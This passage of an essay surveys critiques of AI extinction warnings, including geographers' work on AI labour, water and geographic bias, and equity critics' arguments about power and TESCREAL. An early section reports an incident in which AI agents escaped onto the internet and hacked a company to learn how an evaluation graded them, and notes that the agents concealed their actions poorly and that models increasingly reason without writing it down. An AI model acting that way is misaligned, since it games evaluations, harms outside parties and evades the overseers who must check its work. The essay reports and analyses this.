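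The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance across dozens of revisions. Those reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later noticed, but the agents added caveats and kept the same direction. When the researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

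Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. AI companies have since released stronger models. More importantly, AI can speed up research without replacing researchers. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's statement in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its staff several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. If people supply the judgement and agents do the engineering, progress could accelerate long before an agent can write a good paper alone.

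Narayanan and Kapoor were most clearly wrong about how AI companies would behave. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they admit that they were too confident that developers would take basic precautions. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked another company to find out how an evaluation was grading them. No customer had adopted these agents, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. They also concede that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

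Slow adoption does little to protect against this kind of harm. Hacking also turns capability into power with few people involved, and Kapoor and Narayanan now call it an urgent risk because AI agents can hack on their own. They no longer treat controlling AI as a solved problem, though they think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with capability if companies and governments invest enough in control.

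They think the incidents support their belief that AI's dangers will grow gradually and visibly. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely while the harm was still small. Their belief has held so far, and such warnings give people time to respond. But the warnings depend on agents remaining easy to catch, and Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning.

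## How geographers respond

Amodei, Carlsmith and Narayanan disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they write mostly about what it will do to people in general. Geographers study how life differs from place to place, and many object to treating humanity as one party facing one risk. The engineers who design a model, the workers who label its training data and the people who live near its data centers are often in different countries, and what helps one group can harm another.

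### McLean on care and repair

McLean reads the 2023 extinction statement as a way for technology capitalists to avoid responsibility for harm they already do. McLean proposes putting care, repair and responsibility first, and applying them to the problems AI causes now. This proposal draws on the ideas of "geographies of care" and the "more-than-real".

Geographies of care is the study of who looks after whom, where, and who gets left out. *Computers in Our Cosmos* (Au, 2025) quotes Joan Tronto and Berenice Fisher's definition of care, which includes everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. A nurse and a crew that fixes a water main both provide care in this sense. A geographer would notice, for example, if an AI company ran a helpline for customers in California but offered no counselling to the workers in Nairobi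 who screen violent images for it.

Describing digital life as "more-than-real" is a reminder that digital things have physical causes and effects, which their users seldom see. An online rumour can lead to someone losing a job, and a chatbot's answer uses electricity, and often water, at a data center. People often call what happens online "virtual", which suggests that it is less real than everything else.

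McLean's charge fits some signatories of the statement better than others. Critics can fairly ask executives what they are doing about their own products, but many signatories are professors who have no products.

Other geographers took up the theme in a set of short articles in *Transactions of the Institute of British Geographers*. McLean, Reid and colleagues (2025) introduce the set in *Geographies of responsibility, care and repair in digital worlds of AI*. They ask what duty of care AI's creators have, and whether individuals or groups are responsible for its effects. They accept that AI has "potential for positive ends" but think it has already damaged people, societies and environments, and they aren't sure that anyone can repair the damage.

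Au's article in the set is about computing in outer space. The arms company Lockheed Martin has promoted an AI assistant for spacecraft, and an Amazon representative has talked about astronauts streaming Netflix on Mars. Companies often justify such projects as good for all humankind. Au asks who counts as humankind here, whose idea of benefit the companies have in mind, and who gave them the authority. The Navajo Nation, for instance, has objected since the late 1990s to NASA sending human remains to the Moon. OpenAI's charter makes a similar promise about AGI, so the same questions apply.

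It is less clear what "repair" would involve. *Repairing AI* treats the breakdown of an algorithmic system as an opportunity, because the people who respond to it can develop good practices and inform later rules. This is sensible advice for a faulty benefits system or a biased hiring tool, but it doesn't help with the failure Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which would leave nobody to do the repairs. McLean's alternative is therefore a better answer to present harms than to the survival claim, and anyone who accepts it still needs another plan for superintelligence.

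### The work and materials behind a model

In *The backroads of AI* (2020), Duncan McDuie-Ra and Kalervo Gulson look at AI away from its main centers and contrast two ways of using it in poorer countries, which they call "precision AI" and "populist AI". In the first, the World Bank uses AI to give its experts more power and authority. In the second, India hopes to make AI cheaper and easier to get, at home and in other developing countries. Humanitix's *The Backroads of Artificial Intelligence* advertises a talk in which McDuie-Ra followed the technology from San Francisco to Delhi, where the national strategy had the slogan "AI for All", and on to Manipur, a state on India's far-eastern frontier, where the subject was surveillance and control. The work is older than ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to who uses AI today, but it shows that a slogan like "AI for All" can leave out uses such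 as surveillance.

The labour behind AI is also spread unevenly. In the geography journal *Antipode*, Richard Kirk of the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that a model appears intelligent only because thousands of people have already evaluated and shaped its answers. Companies sell the result and credit the machine. Kirk thinks executives, start-up founders and government contractors keep up this illusion because they gain from it.

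"Only" is too strong, since models learn a great deal from internet text before anyone rates their answers, and computers can now do much of the checking in mathematics and programming. But people also wrote the internet text, and few were paid for its use in training. The Rainforest Journalism Fund describes a series by the journalist Karen Hao that covers Kenya's data-labelling industry. Hao's explanation is partly historical. Former colonies tend to have cheaper labour and weaker privacy laws, so they supply much of the labelling and the data, while the former colonial powers take most of the profit. Obia (2025), in *The politics of locationality*, studies how location affects the development and governance of AI in Africa.

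*Extractive AI*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, lists cobalt, nickel, lithium and several rare-earth metals among the minerals AI needs. Companies often mine them in conflict zones with lax labour rules, using methods that pollute groundwater and destroy habitats.

The most detailed geographical case comes from Chile. Sebastián Lehuedé, a lecturer at King's College London, has worked with urban, peasant and Indigenous communities there and in Colombia, according to AIhub's *Lithium extraction in the Atacama with Sebastián Lehuedé* (2025). His *An elemental ethics for artificial intelligence* (2024) compares two groups of Chilean activists. One opposed a data center Google wanted to build in Santiago, the capital. The other opposes lithium mining in the Atacama, one of the driest deserts in the world.

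Both disputes are largely about water. Operators can cool the chips in a data center by evaporating water or by running more electrical equipment, so saving water often means using more power. In the Atacama, mining companies pump salty water from under the desert into ponds, where the sun evaporates the water and leaves the lithium salts. Lehuedé found that the activists shared a way of judging AI, which he calls "elemental ethics". They ask what the technology does to water and the other elements that people live on, and they object when companies override local and ancestral ways of treating nature.

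AlgorithmWatch's *With Google as My Neighbor, Will There Still Be Water?* reports that activists in several countries fear data centers will cause water shortages and unstable power supplies. In Santiago, activists halted Google's proposed data center, at least for a time. An interview on the website Disconnect credits their success to telling residents what Google was trying to hide. Tironi and Albornoz's *Divergent Futures in a Damaged Territory* (2025) studies the same dispute and describes how supporters of data centers in Chile present them as inevitable, urgent and essential to national progress.

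Fieldwork with people already resisting a project explains their reasons well, but it's a poor way to find out how many of their neighbours agree. It is also hard to say how much of the damage AI causes. Most lithium goes into electric vehicle batteries, so mining in the Atacama would continue without AI companies. The same problem affects energy figures. *The Energized Enclosure of AI* (Davis and Stoneman, 2024) cites Google's report that it emitted 14.3 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2023, 48% more than in 2019. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, and Google's data centers also serve searches, videos and email, so AI accounts for an unknown part of that rise.

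On ownership, Lehuedé's slides *Data Centre Activism in Chile & Beyond* cite a Synergy Research Group estimate that puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American companies, at 63%. A community in Chile may be able to stop one data centre, but it has almost no say in how many the companies build worldwide or what they use them for.

### How models rank places

Geographic inequality also affects models' answers. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro. They gave each model the coordinates, address and surroundings of places around the world and asked it to rate each place from 0.0 to 9.9. On factual matters such as temperature and infant mortality, the ratings followed the real data quite closely.

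Manvi and colleagues then asked the models to rate places by their residents' average intelligence, morality, attractiveness, likability and work ethic. They think an unbiased model would refuse, give every place the same rating, or rate places at random. But the models tended to give higher ratings to places where more infants survive, a rough measure of living conditions. The correlation reached 0.70 for intelligence, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

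To compare models, they calculated a bias score:

bias = correlation with infant survival × average distance of the ratings from their mean × (share of questions answered)²

A model can therefore get a low score if its ratings are unrelated to living conditions, if it rates all places about the same, or if it refuses to answer. Gemini Pro scored 0.77 on morality, with a correlation of 0.63. Its ratings must have differed from their mean by about 1.2 points on average, or more if it refused some questions. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.01, and its answers looked nearly neutral. Manvi and colleagues also examined the probabilities the model gave to each possible rating. When they used these probabilities, its correlation on morality rose from 0.10 to 0.55. The differences between places could be tiny, but they still tended to favour the richer ones.

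Kerche, Zook and Graham, in *The silicon gaze*, collected far more answers, sending 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a model from ChatGPT's maker, in the spring of 2025. A typical query asked which country is safer, Germany or Brazil, and told the model to reply with one name. They asked about each pair twice, once in each order. A country gained a point if it won both times and lost one if it lost both times. With 197 countries, a single question took 38,612 queries. They had 311 questions, which they also asked about states, cities and neighbourhoods in Brazil, Britain and the United States.

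France ranked first for bread. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa ranked low, although many have rich baking traditions. For where people are smarter, the rich countries all ranked near the top, most African countries were in the lowest group, and Chad came last. Kerche and colleagues suggest several reasons. English text made up 93% of the training data for an earlier GPT model, so such a model learns little about places that people mostly write about in other languages. Models also repeat common pairings of words, whether or not evidence supports them. And they may replace a vague quality with something countable, for example by using a country's number of UNESCO sites to rate its artistic heritage.

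These rankings come from forcing the model to choose. When Kerche and colleagues simply asked ChatGPT which country is the best in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria. Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Antonio* (2026) reports that ChatGPT ranked only eight cities as smellier than San Antonio, and includes the defence that ChatGPT is "designed to be objective by default". Kerche and colleagues admit that their method suppresses nuance and might hide the effects of attempts to reduce bias. The study is better evidence of the associations the model has learned than of what most users read. But an AI agent that picks a city for a new office or shortlists job applicants also has to choose, and its user may never see the alternatives.

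### Aligned with whose norms

An aligned system is supposed to act acceptably when its instructions don't cover a situation, but what is acceptable in one country may be rude or illegal in another. *Whose Truth?* (Janowicz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls for "geo-alignment". A system is geo-aligned if, for every question and every place, its range of answers is close enough to the range that would be appropriate there.

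Janowicz and colleagues give the example of pseudoephedrine, a drug for blocked noses. Some countries allow pharmacies to sell it over the counter, while others require a prescription or ban it, and sports authorities have at times restricted it. In June 2025, several AI systems gave only an American answer when asked about it, and none of those tested warned about restrictions in sport. To show how one might measure this failure, the researchers invented figures for users in the United States who ask whether they can buy the drug over the counter.

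| Answer | Appropriate share | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, with an ID | 80% | 99.8% | 70% |
| It requires a prescription | 15% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Careful, it may count as doping | 5% | 0.1% | 10% |

They compare each system with the appropriate shares using a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ L × ln(L / S)

Here *L* is the appropriate share of an answer and *S* is the system's share. The result is zero if the two columns match. System 1 scores about 0.77 and System 2 about 0.03, so System 2 is much better aligned, although it talks about doping too often. Nearly all of System 1's penalty comes from the second row, because the system almost never mentions a prescription to people who may need one.

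The formula works only after someone fills in the column of appropriate shares. A pharmacist could do that for pseudoephedrine, but no one has the trust of all sides to do it for a disputed name or border.

The Gulf of Mexico is a simple case. In early 2025, the US government renamed it the Gulf of America. Google's *Gulf of America name change in the U.S* explains that Google Maps would show the new name to people in the United States, the old name to people in Mexico, and both names to everyone else. Mexico asked Google to restore the old name fully, and its president, Claudia Sheinbaum, threatened to go to court, as Fortune (2025) reported. Leaving out the name doesn't avoid disputes either. According to DW, Iran threatened to sue Google in 2012 for not labelling the water that Iranians call the Persian Gulf and Saudis call the Arabian Gulf.

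A chatbot can give both names and explain the dispute, which is probably the best answer for most people who ask. An agent may not be able to do that. Suppose a Mexican shipping company tells its agent to file a form with an American port, and the form has one box for the body of water. The user is in Mexico, but the reader is in the United States and an unfamiliar name might delay the cargo, so the agent can't choose a name based on the user's location alone.

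A worse problem arises when local norms are unjust. In a country that punishes criticism of its ruler, the authorities might consider propaganda the appropriate answer, while many citizens would prefer the truth. Janowicz and colleagues say that laws, customs and political realities vary by place, but these can also conflict within a single country. Someone still has to decide whether the system should follow the government, the majority or the person asking.

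Anyone who tests models on political questions has to make such decisions too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten prompts about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models in Chinese and in English. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got full marks in both languages, and the Chinese model Qwen3 Max got zero in both. A grader who agreed with Beijing would presumably reverse many of these marks. Several Western models did worse in Chinese than in English, which the study attributes to Chinese text in their training data.

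Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in recent models and many more languages. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. Each model did this ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 responses. Chupilkin then subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from that with the pro-Russian ones, which gave a score from −100 to 100.

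The models' answers favoured Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The balance was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. When Chupilkin matched languages to countries, those with more pro-Ukrainian balances tended to have given Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies, with a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors. The correlation with votes at the United Nations was weaker, at 0.38.

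Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the models' training text, but didn't trace any of it through the data. Results in smaller languages may instead reflect how poorly the models know them. The balance closest to zero, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online. A model that understands Sango badly might give lukewarm ratings to both sides, which would push the balance towards zero and make it look more favourable to Russia. This can't explain the 26-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian, because the models know Russian very well.

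Letting a model look things up doesn't necessarily make its answers more consistent across languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as which country Crimea belongs to, asked in Russian, Ukrainian and English. The model could consult articles from state media. Its answers in different languages disagreed most when it read only the foreign-facing outlets of the country whose language the question was in.

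Telling the model where the user is would be the obvious remedy, but it has side effects. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models a user's country and then made requests that had nothing to do with location. One model, told that the user was in Kiribati and asked for a metaphor about time, wrote that time is a tide in Kiribati. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, referred to the user's country in up to 32% of its answers, compared with 0.04% when it had no location. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 16% of its answers when the country appeared in a profile above the request. Some models treated the word "Unknown" in the location field as a place, and one wrote about "the kingdom of Unknown".

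A stray mention of Kiribati does no harm, but the result matters because a geo-aligned system has to recognise when location is relevant, and these models often couldn't. Col and Chan tried to fix two of the smaller models with further training, but one barely changed and the other got worse.

### Geographers who build AI

Janowicz and colleagues are closer to the technology than McLean is. They work on "GeoAI", which applies AI to maps and other geographic data, and they think geography can make alignment easier. Neighbouring regions often have similar laws and customs, so a model that has learned this pattern could make a reasonable guess about a place with little data. They describe aligning a future superintelligence as a further challenge, and say it is more urgent because such a system might pursue goals that people can't understand.

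Kerche and colleagues are much less hopeful about technical repairs. They argue that bias is "not a correctable anomaly" but an intrinsic feature of AI trained on centuries of unequal record-keeping, and they say they don't aim to fix the answers with more data. The evidence from Manvi and colleagues partly supports both sides. Average bias scores ranged from 0.09 for Llama 2 to 0.54 for Gemini Pro, so developers' choices seem to make a large difference. But the pattern hidden in GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities suggests that a developer can remove bias from the answers without removing the underlying associations.

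Attempts to correct bias can also go wrong. Janowicz and colleagues recall that after Google tried to make Gemini's pictures more diverse, it produced images of black and female Nazi soldiers. Kerche and colleagues call for developers to be more open and for independent audits, according to the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026). Audits would be useful even if no one can remove the bias completely, because a company choosing between two models needs to know which is more biased.

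The American Geographical Society devoted its 2025 symposium to the future of GeoAI. The Map Room's *Warning Signs* quotes a critical review by Adam Simmons, who thought the event "was meant to be a victory lap" but compared its recordings to a flight recorder from a crash. His worries included the closure of geography departments, a gap between industry and universities, and harm from AI itself.

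### What place has to do with extinction

People who accept the survival claim can agree with nearly all of this, because none of it is a reason to raise or lower estimates such as Carlsmith's 5% or Hubinger's 10%. Much of the geographers' work is interpretive. They read company statements, talk to activists and ask whose interests a project serves. The measurements of bias are more exact, but a bias such as underrating African bread doesn't make a model more or less likely to escape human control.

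*Extractive AI* claims that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's effect on the environment. If so, the two concerns compete for attention, but both could still be valid. A data center could drain an aquifer while running a dangerous model. The concerns overlap in part, since companies racing to build more powerful models are also racing to build data centers. A slower pace would give both safety researchers and water authorities more time.

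The most direct reply to the geographers is that extinction would spare no place, so for this one outcome humanity does share a single risk. If a superintelligence killed everyone, a family in the Atacama would lose as much as a family in San Francisco, and it has as much reason to want the danger taken seriously.

Most harms from AI would affect some places more than others. In Carlsmith's example, the AI that cut off power to town B was no threat to humanity, but it was a disaster for the town. If AI agents took over much of the internet, as Amodei fears they could, countries with few security engineers would probably take longer to recover. The benefits would be uneven too. Bostrom's point that the old and gravely ill have more to gain from an early superintelligence also applies to people in countries where lives are short, if the cures reach them.

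Geography also affects who decides whether to take the risk. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, are choosing how fast to build systems that some of their own staff think could kill everyone. Their own governments can regulate them. The Chilean activists could object to a data center because Google needed permission to build it in Santiago, but a company would not need Chile's permission to train a superintelligence in California.

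## How equity critics respond

Equity critics think people should worry less about a machine with goals of its own than about a few companies deciding how fast to build AI and what to build it for. They also distrust the ideas that gave rise to the fear of such machines, and they object to its effect on what gets attention in public debate. A person can accept any one of these objections without the others.

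### Power

On the day the extinction statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever people fear from a rogue AI, and much sooner. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, later co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The three argued that the greatest dangers in the history of technology have come from people who used machines to gather wealth and power. They added that the company heads who signed the statement were very well placed to do this and were asking for rules that would strengthen their position.

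Lazar and colleagues also argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, company leaders should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to governments. If the danger is far off, they argued, more urgent problems should come first. They assumed that most signatories thought it was far off, which was probably true in 2023. It is less true now that Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement is starting and Christiano has warned that people could soon lose control of AI permanently. Anyone who believes these forecasts has less reason to treat the danger as secondary and more reason to ask why companies are still running their data centers.

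The point about rogue humans isn't a reason to ignore rogue AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, consider the related argument that preventing human recklessness and malice would also prevent AI catastrophes. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.) They reply that one can call any disaster a human failing, since someone built or released the machine, but that this doesn't show which failings to prevent. To find out, researchers may have to study how an AI could take over.

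The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centers because he thinks people aren't organized to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of doing so. This reasoning could justify building almost any number of power stations for a machine that doesn't exist yet. The institute adds that talk of AGI changes who counts as an expert. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, but people who forecast that AGI will transform all work treat them as bystanders.

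According to the institute, warnings of extinction also help the industry by making flawed systems look all-powerful and encouraging an arms race with China. This argument is less convincing than its criticism of Schmidt. People who expect AGI to fix the climate want more data centers, but those who fear it will kill everyone usually want AI companies to slow down or stop. A frightened government could still wrongly decide to speed up to stay ahead of its rivals.

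In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch object to the arithmetic behind some of the warnings. Their organization takes long-term risks seriously but rejects the way longtermists weigh them. They define longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people gives a result that outweighs any harm that affects only the living, including violations of their rights. The 1% is also an opinion, and nobody can check it by repeated trials as they could the odds of a coin toss.

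Both criticisms are fair, but the survival claim doesn't depend on counting future people. More than eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to over 80 million expected deaths. Someone who rejects such calculations and thinks only about rights can object even more simply that no company may risk the lives of people who never agreed to it. Someone who refuses to estimate the danger numerically still has to decide whether to allow the next training run.

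Other critics see the warning as a way to gain power. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology leaders as "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his worry that people who accept AGI as inevitable "stop asking whether it should be built". In 2023, an essay in The Nation called Silicon Valley itself the existential risk, citing spyware, the surveillance of migrants and a long-standing contempt for democracy. These are serious charges, but the essay doesn't explain how these problems could end humanity.

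People who fear losing control of AI have their own reasons to care about concentrated power. If a few executives decide in private how much risk to take, nobody outside can correct their mistakes. O'Sullivan asks whether anyone should build AGI, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to decide that no one should.

### The reply to the September warnings

Amodei's essay of September 2026 was an awkward case for these critics, because he was asking for limits on his own industry. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed that AI development should slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

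In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but objects that he would let the industry shape its own rules. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, and compares them to the supervisors who work on site at some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that banks take them seriously because of the threat of heavy fines.

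Karpf then asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. Karpf expects the result to resemble the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

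This is a better criticism than the charge of bad faith, because it holds even if everyone involved is sincere. It also fits the report that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, since a law could have required it to do so. Karpf acknowledges that Amodei wants the government to make evaluation mandatory, so the two disagree mainly about who should write the rules.

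Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), was much harsher. "Magical machine gods don't exist," she told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. She interprets the warnings as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "we, the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

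Gebru's reading fits executives who warn about AI while racing to build it. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who doesn't want anyone to build a superintelligence, let alone control one. Gebru also linked the warnings to the companies' planned share offerings and the defence contracts they want, then said the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. Her account explains little about the share offerings, because it would fit whether or not the companies sold shares.

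### TESCREAL

Gebru also has a theory about why anyone wants to build AGI. In 2023, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, she and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined an acronym for seven overlapping movements:

- **Transhumanism** holds that people should use technology to overcome ageing and other limits of the human body and mind.
- **Extropianism** was an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism.
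- **Singularitarianism** expects an intelligence explosion and hopes to make it a good one.
- **Cosmism** looks forward to humans and their machine descendants spreading through space.
- **Rationalism** here means a modern community, centered on the website LessWrong, that tries to reason better.
- **Effective altruism** uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good.
- **Longtermism** gives great or overriding weight to the far future.

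Gebru and Torres argued in the journal *First Monday* in 2024 that the drive to build AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. Eugenicists wanted to "improve" the human population, mostly by controlling who had children, and governments sterilised many people against their will for this purpose. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the history as two waves. The first goes back to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. The second came with technologies such as genetic engineering, which offered a way to redesign people directly. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this second wave.

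The clearest historical link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia includes this connection in its guide to the paper. The later links are people who belonged to several of the movements, such as Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later wrote the best-known book about superintelligence.

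Torres explained why this matters in a 2023 Truthdig article, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* For some longtermists, an existential catastrophe would destroy prospects such as colonising the universe and simulating perhaps as many as 10<sup>58</sup> happy digital people. Torres asks who chose this future, and notes that its supporters rarely consider what Muslims, feminists or disabled people might want.

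These ideas can affect what people are willing to sacrifice. When someone asked Yudkowsky on Twitter how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors to form a viable population, because that would still leave "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Someone who cared only about people now alive would be very unlikely to give that answer.

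But the origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. Galton also pioneered the statistical idea of correlation, which Manvi and colleagues used to show that language models are biased against poorer places. Their result is no weaker because a eugenicist helped invent the method. The argument that a superintelligence would be hard to control should likewise be judged by whether its steps hold.

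Many people outside the seven movements have also given the warning. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces it back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863, twenty years before Galton coined the word "eugenics", alluded to machines dominating humanity. Turing raised the worry before Huxley popularised "transhumanism". Torres finds it "unfortunate" that Hinton and Bengio joined the warnings, which suggests that the two came from outside the movements.

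Gebru and Torres can answer that they are explaining why companies pursue AGI, which is a separate question from whether AGI would be dangerous. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their paper this way. Globaia's guide adds that not everyone associated with the movements holds all of these views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these views. These qualifications make the theory fairer but harder to test, since it can't predict what any particular engineer believes.

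Gebru and Torres also claim that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that AI systems harm marginalised groups as a result. The historical links alone can't establish that. If the builders' ideology caused the harm, models from companies with no ties to these movements should be noticeably less biased. Kerche and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that models learn mostly from English text and from centuries of unequal record-keeping, which would affect anyone who trains a model on the internet. Gebru and Torres could reply that only people who want AGI would train one model on all that text.

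They also make an argument about safety testing that doesn't depend on history. In their abstract, part of which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they say that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an "undefined" system like AGI for safety. An engineer can check a program that reads chest X-rays against thousands of scans with known diagnoses. No one can list everything people might ask a general system to do, so no one can test it on all of those tasks in advance.

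Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that developers can't safely run the final test on a superintelligence. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks and give up on AGI, so both pairs think companies should stop trying to build it, though they agree on little else. The argument about testing proves less than it seems to, because people work safely beside doctors and pilots even though nobody has tested everything they might do. But employers know a good deal about how people generally behave, and have had much less time to learn about AI agents.

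Torres accepts that literal extinction would be terrible but sees no plausible account of how AGI could cause it. Bostrom has suggested microscopic factories that produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots that seek out their targets, and Yudkowsky has suggested tiny machines that replicate in the air. If defenders of these scenarios say a superintelligence could do things that look like magic to us, Torres replies that anything could then happen, including nothing. Torres also rejects the argument that the stakes justify worrying about even a minute probability, because the same reasoning would require handing over $5 to a mugger who threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe.

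This is a good reply to anyone who relies on a minute probability, but Hubinger and Hinton put the figure at around 10%. A person can also expect to lose to Stockfish without knowing each move. But the comparison helps only if taking over the world is, like chess, a contest that intelligence can win, and Torres is right to ask for evidence of that.

### Attention

In 2023, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers the editorial. In September 2026, Gebru still argued that talk of extinction can obscure present harms and the people responsible for them, according to NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026).

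Experiments can test part of this claim. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online studies with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards.

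Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate dangers or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

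The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed relative to the control group. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large by chance alone, adjusted for the number of tests.

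| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The one decrease, 0.42 points in the second study, just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the studies. Without it, tests at that threshold would produce three or four false positives on average, even if the headlines had no effect.

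The third study tested for the drop again and didn't find it. Its reported figures imply a margin of error of about ±0.3 points, so a true drop of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with them. Participants in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about discrimination or job losses. But participants answered soon after reading, and years of coverage might affect them differently. Participants could also rate every danger a ten, while newspapers and legislatures have limited space and time and must choose which dangers to address.

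*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, rightly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as evidence about whether talk of extinction changes which problems institutions fund, study and regulate.

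### Money and law

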